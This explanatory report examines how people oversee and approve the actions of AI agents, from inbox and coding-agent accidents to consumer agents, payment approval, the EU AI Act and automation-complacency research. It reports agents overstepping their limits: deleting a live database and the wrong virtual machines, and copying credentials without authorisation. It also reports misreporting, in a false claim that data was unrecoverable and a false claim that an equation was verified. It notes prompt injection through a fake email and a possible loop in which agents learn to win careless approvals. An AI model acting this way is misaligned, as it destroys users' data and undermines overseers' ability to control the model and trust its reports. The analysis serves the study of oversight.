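Yue called the accident a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. The agent had waited for her approval there, and she wrongly assumed it would do the same in her real inbox. Approval fatigue does not explain the accident, because no prompt ever appeared for her to approve carelessly. She wanted to review every deletion, and she noticed quickly when the agent went ahead without her.

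The earlier success was weaker evidence than it probably felt. Suppose the agent had taken 200 actions without a failure. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − p)^200. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 per cent, so we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. This is the same 3/n rule that applied to OpenAI's confirmation tests.

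| Actions without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 5,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 700 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 or 2 |

Even these limits are too optimistic, because an agent's actions are not independent. Yue's agent lost or overrode her instruction once, and hundreds of unwanted actions followed. For such failures it makes more sense to count sessions rather than actions. If the 200 actions were spread over ten sessions, she had seen only ten successes, and up to 26 per cent of sessions could still go wrong.

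The limits also apply only to actions of the same kind under the same conditions. In the compaction example, the chance of losing the instruction was zero in the toy inbox and 46 per cent in the real one. Ten thousand successful actions in the toy inbox would have lowered the limit to 0.03 per cent without testing compaction once. A copy of the real inbox would have been a far better test, since Yue could have run the agent on thousands of messages without losing any real email.

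### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Joints in the booster rockets had performed worse than designed. When a shuttle returned safely, NASA accepted that performance as tolerable and judged the next result against it instead of the original standard. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA's standard went from cautious to very risky without the organisation realising how far it had moved. The essay *Normalization of deviance* compares this to drivers who speed because the traffic around them does.

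Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses the term for a "gradual and systemic over-reliance" on the output of language models (quoted in wonro, *Feeding on Garbage*). Over-reliance can lead to accidents when a model makes an ordinary mistake, such as losing context. Rehberger considers it more dangerous when an attacker exploits this reliance, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Commenting on the essay in December 2025, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about such attacks before one caused real economic harm.

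The analogy with Challenger only partly fits Yue's accident. Like NASA, she took a run of good results as a reason to accept more risk. But NASA had seen damage, explained it away and got used to it, whereas Yue reported no warning signs from her toy inbox and extrapolated too far from its clean record. Vaughan also studied a large organisation with written standards and formal reviews over many years. Yue was one person trying out a new program for a few weeks, and there was no established standard for how much email an agent should handle unsupervised.

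Vaughan's idea fits better where people relax a safeguard step by step. A programmer might begin by approving every command, then allow all Python commands, and later turn off the prompts, each time because nothing had gone wrong since the last change. Turning off the prompts seems a small step from last month's settings, but she might hesitate if she compared it with her original practice. Relaxing a rule can still be reasonable if the agent has improved or the rule was too strict to begin with. The idea is most useful as a reason to check which standard one is comparing against.

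### Replit and GPT-5.6

A similar accident had happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could.

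Lemkin's instruction was also just text in a conversation. In both cases, the agent's explanation afterwards was unreliable. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there.

OpenAI has since found the same kind of behaviour in its own models. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) reports that the flagship model, Sol, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things users had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. OpenAI took coding sessions from inside the company, had both models continue them from the same point with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade the results for severity. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

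In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are software versions of computers. Sol could not find them by name, so it picked three others without asking, ended the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its files, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

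Sol also wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it had not. This matters for approval too, because users often rely on an agent's report of one step to decide on the next.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited them. That tendency would make compaction more dangerous, because if a summary dropped the words "don't action until I tell you to", the model would have no reason to wait.

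OpenAI cautions that these results do not directly measure the risk to its customers, whose work differs from its staff's. It also says people should supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. OpenAI reports that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

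In July, users outside OpenAI began to report damage from Sol. The investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. He had given it full access to his computer, and it used a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the trash.

### Undo, backups and staged access

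Shumer's files were much harder to recover than Yue's emails because of how each system handles deletion. A company that builds an agent can have it move items to the trash, wherever possible, instead of deleting them permanently. Then even a user who approves everything without reading it can recover what she lost if she notices in time. Yue's hundreds of missing messages were hard to miss. But if an agent trashes one letter from the tax office along with 300 newsletters, the user may not look for it until after the 30 days are up.

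A backup can protect her for longer, but only if the agent cannot reach it, because an agent with full access to a computer can also delete a backup stored there. After the accident at Replit, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on the development copy can then make the same mistake without touching customers' records.

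Staged access limits what the agent can do. Yue had only asked for suggestions, which an agent can make by reading email without changing it. Gmail lets users grant read-only access, and with only that access, the agent couldn't have deleted anything even if it lost her instruction. But Yue would have had to delete the messages herself, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

If the suggestions were good, she could let the agent archive messages, and later trash up to 20 a day, with software outside the model enforcing the limit. After ten days without a mistake, she would have 200 successes in her real inbox, which is better evidence than any number of successes in the toy inbox. If the agent failed on the eleventh day, she would have at most 20 messages to restore.

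None of these measures can take back an email the agent has sent or private data it has disclosed. Staged access can prevent both as long as the user withholds permission to send anything. Once she grants that permission, she again depends on an approval prompt, a standing rule or automated review to stop the wrong message before it goes out.

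## Gemini Spark and dots, personal agents for the general public

In 2026 Google and OpenAI built personal agents into services that people already used, so people didn't have to install a program like OpenClaw and connect it to their mailbox themselves. Gizmodo (2026) credits OpenClaw with starting the craze and describes Google's Gemini Spark, announced on 19 May, as a big company's version of it. OpenAI introduced its agents, dots, on 29 September. Both products run on the company's computers and keep working when the user closes her laptop. Google and OpenAI both say their agents check with the user before important actions, but users can also let them do a lot without asking again.

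### What Spark can do in a Google account

A user asks Spark in ordinary language to do a task, such as clearing newsletters out of her inbox. In a demonstration at the launch, Josh Woodward, a vice president at Google, had Spark collect information from documents, emails and chats and draft an email in his style. In another, Spark listed what guests were bringing to a block party and updated the list when a new email arrived.

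The table is based on Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*.

| Service | What Spark can do | When the user has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Search, label and archive messages, draft, reply and forward | Before it sends anything |
| Calendar | Answer invitations, create, move and cancel events | Before it changes her data |
| Docs, Sheets and Slides | Create and edit files | Before it edits a shared file |
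| Drive | Find, rename and delete files | Before it changes her data |
| Google Tasks | Add, change and delete reminders | Not for bulk changes to private tasks |
| Websites | Browse, fill in forms, shop | Before each browsing task, and again before it submits a form or buys something |

The middle column is more certain than the last one. Google says Spark is "designed to" ask before "certain actions", and its examples are sending messages, changing data, making purchases and submitting web forms. As with ChatGPT's cloud browser, that wording doesn't make clear whether asking for approval depends on the model. Google is firmer about shared documents, saying the user will "need to review and confirm" the planned edits.

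The exception for Google Tasks is easy to overlook. A user who has read that Spark asks before changing her data would reasonably expect it to ask before deleting 80 reminders, even if a to-do list rarely contains anything irreplaceable. Google advises users to review their requests before submitting them. The wording of the request is then the last safeguard, and a request such as "clear out the old ones" could mean several things.

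### Browsing with Chrome

For shopping, travel and restaurant reservations, Spark can use Chrome auto browse, a feature that operates websites for the user. It can work in her own Chrome browser, where she is probably signed in to many sites, or in a separate browser on a remote computer. If she closes her laptop during a task, Spark may move the task to the remote browser, where it has to wait for her if a website requires her to sign in.

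Spark asks the user for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. Gemini, the model behind it, chooses which websites to use and may share her personal information with them, including her contact details and files. Google tells her to review the plan first. Spark should ask again before it buys something, but she agrees at the start to Gemini's choice of websites and to sharing information with them. She may not yet know what information a particular site will require.

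If she changes her mind, she has to press the stop button in Spark's text box to cancel the task. The stop button in Chrome's side panel stops the browsing but not necessarily the task. Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, possibly with the remote browser or a different tool. Someone who sees Spark filling in the wrong address may well press the nearer button, in the side panel, and assume that she has ended the task. This is still an improvement on OpenClaw, where Summer Yue had to guess which words would stop the agent.

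### What runs while the user is away

A schedule starts a task at a set time or when something happens, such as a flight delay. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the announcement for Australia, suggests having Spark look for local events every Friday at eight, add them to a document and put up to three of the best in the user's calendar. The user gives that instruction once. If Spark finds three events every week, it adds 156 calendar entries in a year, all chosen after the user agreed.

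In the same announcement, Google says Spark is designed to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". On its help page, however, Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks because a user who is offline when a schedule runs "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action".

The promise and the warning can both be true, because Spark could wait for an answer before sending an email and still put the wrong events in a calendar overnight. Google also says its safeguards do not guarantee protection and that the user's active supervision is the most important way to reduce the risk, but users cannot supervise an agent while they sleep.

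Some schedules also let other people set off a task. Another schedule Google suggests copies the details of every new flight or hotel confirmation into a spreadsheet. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send her a fake hotel confirmation, perhaps with hidden instructions for the agent. Google warns that such instructions could lead an agent to take private information from her emails and post it on a public website. Spark restricts its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task, and a schedule that only adds rows to a spreadsheet shouldn't need to visit any sites. A schedule that also booked a taxi to the hotel would give an attacker more ways to misuse the agent.

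The user can undo an action in Gmail, Calendar or Docs by clicking a link in Spark's confirmation and reversing it herself. Deleting three unwanted events takes less than a minute. If Spark has edited several spreadsheets overnight, she first has to find out what it changed. A panel beside the task lists the files Spark read or updated. Nothing similar exists for a form that Spark has submitted to a website, so she would have to contact the company.

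When a user turns Spark off, her schedules pause, and they resume when she turns it back on. Someone who turned Spark off in June because a schedule kept going wrong, then turned it back on in September for help with a holiday, would restart that schedule too.

### The rules for dots

Each dot has a name, a memory and its own computer in the cloud. The user can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, give it a goal and leave it to work between conversations. OpenAI's Custom Rules let her decide which actions the dot may take on its own, which need her approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Yan's participants had the same three choices for their standing rules.

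A dot can look through connected apps for useful information before anyone asks it to, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to the company's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can read from permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly send messages, change content in the apps or control a browser or computer. Neither the user's Custom Rules nor the dot can override these restrictions.

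Like read-only access to Gmail, this limit holds even if the model forgets or misunderstands something. But it covers only the research, and the ordinary rules apply when the dot acts on what it has found. A misleading email that gets into the dot's notes could therefore influence a later task, although any checks on that task would still apply.

Proactive research also makes overreach harder to define. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. She didn't ask for this, so she can't judge whether the proposal goes too far by comparing it with a request, and has to decide from scratch whether she wants it. That is easy for a $300 refund. It is harder in another of OpenAI's examples, where a dot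 proposes new shifts for the volunteers at an event she is organising, because she needs to know details such as who can't work on Saturdays.

Dots, ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, share the same permissions for connected apps. If a user loosens a permission during a chat because she is watching every step and is tired of the questions, the looser setting also applies to a dot working while she is out. Separate settings would be more trouble to manage, but they would let her allow ChatGPT to do more while she is watching than a dot can do while she is away.

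Withdrawing access is also only partly effective. If the user disconnects an app, the dot can no longer read new information from it but keeps what it has saved. At launch she could not view or edit individual memories, and Engadget's December article *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that she still could not delete them one by one. To clear them, she has to delete the whole dot. After a few months, that would also erase everything useful it had learned about her, so many people will probably keep memories they would rather remove.

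### Buying a sweater with ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things. Suppose a user asks her dot for a navy sweater under $100. The purchase goes like this:

1. She saves an eligible card in Wallet. She only has to do this once.
2. The dot looks for sweaters on its cloud computer and takes one to the checkout.
3. Wallet shows her the merchant, the item, the total and the selected card.
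4. She approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
5. The payment network creates a token, which stands in for her card and has its own number, security code and expiry date.
6. The dot uses the token at the shop's normal checkout, and the network charges her real card.

The shop and the dot never see her actual card number. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* says the user can also review any shipping or recurring-payment terms before she approves the purchase. These terms are worth checking because a $12 first box of coffee may be the start of a subscription.

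After she approves buying the sweater, her bank can still decline the payment or the shop can refuse the order, so OpenAI tells users to check the merchant's own confirmation.

The approval in Wallet is an enforced gate, unlike Operator's confirmations. The payment network creates the token only after the user approves, so a dot that fails to recognize the order button still has no card number to enter.

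The gate protects only purchases that go through Wallet. With the user's approval, a dot can also sign in to websites using her saved passwords, and some shops will already have her card on file and can charge it without a token. OpenAI says that dots check with the user before important actions, which should include placing an order, but that check probably depends on the model again.

Face ID confirms that the right person is approving the purchase, but not that she has noticed the sweater is black. People also unlock their phones with it many times a day, so the check itself may become automatic. Otherwise, the design fits the research on security warnings quite well. The approval screen should appear much less often than a coding agent's prompts, it looks different from the chat, and users can see the total at a glance.

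Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. If a shop charges $190 for a $90 sweater, the record should help the user. If the user approved the wrong size without reading, the record may help the shop instead, because it shows that the user agreed. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a faulty item. The user could probably return a sweater in the wrong size, but booking the wrong non-refundable hotel room would cost more.

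### Spending limits and approval in advance

OpenAI expects people to eventually let agents handle whole purchases. Users would approve purchases in advance by setting a spending cap, certain types of goods or a period of time, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). OpenAI says this would come with stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records. The first release did not include advance approval, and on 2 December the company still said that users review and approve every purchase.

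A rule like this makes most sense for small purchases. Suppose reading the approval screen takes 20 seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, so each check costs her about 17 cents. Assume also that she always catches a mistake when she looks, and that a wrong purchase is a complete loss. (These figures are invented.)

| Price of the order | Checking pays if more than this share of orders is wrong |
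|---|---|
| $30 | 1 in 180 |
| $100 | 1 in 600 |
| $600 | 1 in 3,600 |

If one order in 1,000 is wrong, she should check the $600 order and can let the others go through. If she could return most wrong purchases for a refund, she would have even less reason to check.

A spending limit protects a user differently depending on whether it applies to each order or to a month's total. If she allows groceries up to $80 an order and the agent mistakenly repeats an $80 order every day, she spends $2,400 in 30 days without exceeding the limit. With a limit of $300 a month, the mistake could cost her at most $300 that month. A designer could require both limits and have the software notify her when the agent places the same order twice in a week.

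Software can reliably check whether a purchase is within an approved sum, but the category is harder to check because the software has to judge, for example, whether a $70 bottle of whisky counts as groceries. A user might do better to approve a specific purchase, such as one brand of cat food once a month.

### From $100 a month to $20

Both companies started with their more expensive plans and then moved to cheaper ones. The dates in the table are from 2026.

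| Date | Product | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Spark | Trusted testers that week, then subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
| 29 July | Spark | Google AI Pro subscribers in Australia, over the following weeks |
| 29 September | Dots | ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium users; Enterprise customers as a beta, off by default |
| 13 November | Wallet | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States |
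| 19 November | Dots | A small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers |
| 2 December | Dots | Plus subscribers worldwide; Enterprise customers, now on by default |
| 2 December | Wallet | Plus subscribers in the United States |

When Google announced Spark, it introduced a $100-a-month Ultra plan alongside the existing $200 one. The cheapest individual plan that included a dot went from ChatGPT Pro, which also started at $100 a month, to Plus, at $20, in 64 days.

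At the briefing on 2 December, OpenAI said that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion used it each week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). About one user in twelve therefore pays, and Go, a cheaper paid plan than Plus, doesn't include dots, so the great majority of ChatGPT users still can't create one. Engadget asked when free accounts might get dots, but OpenAI had no date. The figures don't measure how many people have created a dot or let one act for them.

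For Enterprise customers, the change of default may matter more than the price. In September an administrator had to turn dots on, but by December they were on unless an administrator turned them off. An employee presumably still has to create a dot and connect apps to it, so the new default does not by itself give an agent access to anyone's mailbox. Administrators can also separately disable a dot's web browsing, network access or computer use. Because dots are on by default and cost Enterprise customers nothing extra until 13 January 2027, the number of companies that have them will be weak evidence of how many chose to have them, as with Copilot's bundling.

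### Testing the pattern of release

A company could first give an agent to a few people and have it ask before each important step. Once they were used to it, the company could offer it to many more people and let them approve more in advance. This would be sensible if the agent had done well in the meantime, but if users had simply stopped objecting, the company would be basing a product decision on approval fatigue.

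OpenAI's record partly fits the pattern. OpenAI widened access to dots, and in the same announcement it said a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". Repeating fewer questions can be an improvement, but the dot has to judge what a permission covers. A user who lets her dot email Jane about Thursday's lunch has not agreed to an email about Jane's salary. Automated review, now the default in most Claude apps, has the same problem.

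Other parts of OpenAI's record don't fit. From the first day, when only the more expensive plans had access, users could authorise a dot to take some actions independently. OpenAI introduced the looser default for connected health data on 14 September, two weeks before the first dots. It justified the change by citing the choices of Health users who had already decided to connect their data, so they are a poor guide to what the public wants. Advance consent for purchases, the broadest kind, is only planned.

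Google's record supports only the part about access. The company took ten weeks to go from trusted testers to announcing Spark for Pro subscribers in Australia. But users could set up recurring tasks from the start, so they could give consent in advance before access widened. In May, Google said Spark would check before "major actions". In July it named spending money and sending emails, and its help page adds changes to data and web forms. There is no sign that Spark now asks for approval less often, though the longer list does not prove that it asks more often.

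OpenAI has also released features that act for the user without first limiting them to its expensive plans. MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025) describes Instant Checkout, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 for Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States at the same time. It handled only one item per purchase, and the user tapped "Buy" and explicitly confirmed each step, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*. In October 2026 OpenAI let people on every plan connect iCloud Mail and Calendar to ChatGPT, which can update calendar events.

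ChatGPT Work requires the user to approve important actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. The same notes list Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu users as the first to get it in July, with other paid plans to follow.

The cost of computing could explain much of this. Changing one calendar event takes little computing, but a dot launched with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and has its own computer that may run for hours. A company with limited capacity would offer such a product to its best-paying customers first even if it had no worries about safety. Cost is a less convincing explanation for the regional limits. Dots were unavailable to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK until December, and Google still excludes those places and Nigeria from Spark. Differences in regulation are a likely reason, though neither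 company gives that reason in its release information.

The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use, and to work on compatibility and reliability with businesses, banks and payment networks, before expanding access to Wallet. It opened Wallet to Plus subscribers 19 days later. That may have been long enough to find faults in the checkout, but it was too short to learn how people approve purchases after six months of correct purchases, when their attention is most likely to have declined.

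To show that wider access followed from better performance, OpenAI or Google could publish how often users refuse a proposed purchase, reverse an agent's change or complain about an unexpected action. OpenAI says dots have become faster, more reliable and better at checking in at the right time, but without figures nobody outside the company can tell how much they have improved.

### Popular apps and shops that refuse agents

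Digital Trends reports that OpenAI launched dots only days after Muse, Meta's personal agent, had dominated the app charts. App charts are better evidence of curiosity than of trust, since someone can download an agent and never connect their email to it. Muse also requires a security check before a purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

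Press reactions were often wary. *Dots Are OpenAI's New Personal Agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) introduced the product to Engadget's readers with the words "Sure, seems safe." One of the top-rated comments below MacRumors' article on Instant Checkout, with 24 votes, was "I will absolutely NOT be doing that". These are individual reactions, not survey results, and people who comment on such articles are unlikely to be typical.

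Some companies ban purchases by agents. In November 2026 Engadget named Delta, United Airlines and Amazon among them. It suspected that Amazon was acting more from envy than from caution, because its own chatbots were not yet good enough. A shop's ban overrides the customer's decision to use an agent, so she has to place the order herself even if she has approved it with a face scan.

Other shops block agents by accident. Security software may mistake a dot for an attack, and fraud checks may flag a genuine purchase because a machine made it. OpenAI has published guidance for businesses and is working with fraud prevention companies, including Forter and Riskified, so their systems recognise these orders. It also recommends that websites identify its agents by the digital signatures on their requests.

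Chase helped to build Wallet, but only an account's primary holder can use a Chase card there, and at launch nobody could add a virtual card. Some people use virtual cards because they can limit or cancel them, so users had one less way to contain a mistake. Card issuers still check each transaction after the user has approved it. A bank that declines unusual payments may catch errors the user missed, but it will also block some purchases the user wanted.

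These refusals can affect what a user buys without her noticing. If she asks for the cheapest flight to Chicago, a dot that cannot pay Delta or United may propose the cheapest flight it can book. The approval screen would show her the airline, the price and her card, but not any cheaper flight the dot had left out.

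## Human monitoring of automation, in research and in the EU AI Act

Google calls the user's active supervision the most important way to reduce the risks of Gemini Spark. The European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of some other AI systems. Article 14 sets out what the people overseeing these systems must be able to do. Research since the 1980s on automation gives reason to doubt that people can do all of it.

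### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

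- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Suppose the software rejects an applicant because it misreads a career break as a lack of experience. A recruiter who can override the decision can put the applicant back on the list, but she first has to notice the mistake, perhaps among 300 correct rejections. A company can build an override or a stop button into its product, but noticing depends on the recruiter. Summer Yue had the opposite problem with OpenClaw. She saw the mistake almost at once but had no reliable way to stop it.

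Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming a psychological bias in the Act. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is easier than preventing it. A training course and an on-screen warning might be enough to make the recruiter aware, though the Act's general requirement for effective oversight could call for more.

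The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law for police, border or asylum work.

### Dates and scope

The EU planned to apply these rules from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Negotiators wanted the necessary standards and guidance to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

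Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two ways a system can count as high-risk, which are belonging to a regulated product and being used in one of the fields the Act lists. An agent that moves a meeting or buys a sweater meets neither condition, so most everyday agents probably fall outside Article 14.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk could depend on how it is used. If an employer used an email agent to sort job applications, that use might count as high-risk, even if the same agent had previously only filed newsletters. It would then be legally difficult to determine whether the agent's developer or the employer had to comply.

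### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described why people struggle to supervise machines that work well. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

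Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to make repeated corrections. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether something is wrong with the plant or he has misjudged his own correction. He also usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

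An operator who takes over from the automation also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something where little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms must watch for faults, much as a second model now checks the actions of some agents. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

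If a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than people do, the operator has no good way to check it and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She also expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience dealing with faults.

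Someone whose agent has answered her email for three months has probably lost little skill at writing it, but she may no longer know what she has promised to whom. If so, she cannot tell at a glance whether "Tell Jane the contract is ready" is right. The operators Bainbridge described took at least a quarter of an hour to catch up, while people often answer an approval prompt in seconds. A programmer who relies on an agent could lose both her skill and her knowledge of the current code.

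Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and her knowledge of particular plants, and ran no experiment for the paper. She explains how skill and attention can fail but does not estimate how quickly or how far.

### An experiment on complacency

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), which reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be one of these experiments, which had 24 adult participants.

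Each participant used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four gauges. When a pointer moved out of range, a red light usually came on and the computer corrected the fault. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it alternated between high and low from block to block.

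| Computer's reliability | Faults it caught per block | Faults left to the person | Left to the person over ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

In the first block, the participants with constant and variable reliability showed no significant difference in how often they caught faults the automation had missed. After that, those with variable reliability did better in every block. Their detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the automatic monitoring. The participants used to constant reliability then improved, but did not catch up with the other group.

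The number of faults people had to handle does not explain the result, because the two constant conditions, averaged together, had 45 faults per person, the same as the variable one. The researchers found no significant difference between high and low constant reliability. People became complacent even about a computer that missed seven faults in every 16. But each of these two conditions probably had only six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

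Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people judge a system early and stop revising that judgement if its reliability stays constant, but keep revising it if the reliability changes. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed, so competition for attention also mattered. People usually delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else, which makes the agent harder to monitor.

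The computer detects about 72 per cent of faults on average. If a person catches 80 per cent of the remaining faults, the combined detection rate is 94 per cent. If she catches only 30 per cent of them (an invented figure), the combined rate is 80 per cent.

Participants were told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, however, so these do not explain the difference between them. The result is harder to apply to current agents, which may go wrong only once in hundreds of actions. The researchers thought complacency could remain a problem at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they did not test this.

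Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. People with automation bias fail to act when the system gives no alarm, and they follow its advice when it is wrong.

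Awareness is therefore a weak safeguard for Article 14 to rely on, since a recruiter may know about automation bias and still accept a bad ranking. The review also found that the bias can affect teams, so a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may repeat the first one's mistake. But training might reduce the bias even if it cannot prevent it, and two people who check separately should catch more errors than one person would, unless they always make the same mistakes.

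### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that using agents over a long period erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

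Their position paper reviews other people's studies without adding a new experiment. The evidence that people rely too much on AI is fairly direct. In one study they cite, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people wrongly took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

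The evidence for lasting loss of ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of declining skill and critical thinking, many of them about students or chatbot users. They also cite a study in which people who used a language model to write essays showed less connectivity between brain regions while writing. This could simply mean that the tool was doing some of the work. It does not prove that these people would later write worse essays without it.

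To show that overseeing an agent weakens the overseer, researchers would have to follow people for months and test them without the agent before and after. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study of agents and instead infer the effect from Bainbridge's account of operators, research on other AI tools and what developers say about their own work. The inference is reasonable for skills that people stop practising. It remains unclear whether approving an agent's actions does harm beyond the lack of practice.

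### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. If tired users approve plans without examining them, the developer may count these approvals as successes. Training then reinforces whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which make it harder for the next user to notice a problem.

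Suppose an agent produces 100 plans, 10 of them bad, and can describe each plan either in detail or in a confident summary. These figures are invented.

| How the agent describes its plans | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In detail | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% |
| In a confident summary | 90 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 96% |

The plans are identical, but a developer who trained the agent to win approvals would favour the summary, and three times as many bad plans would run. This could happen without anyone intending it. Users would also get less practice at reading detailed plans, so they might miss even more in the next round.

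Each link in this loop is plausible, and there is evidence for some of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they do not identify a product in which careless approvals have made an agent harder to oversee. The loop would be weaker if a developer also trained on whether the action turned out well, or gave little weight to approvals that took half a second.

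### Three objections and their replies

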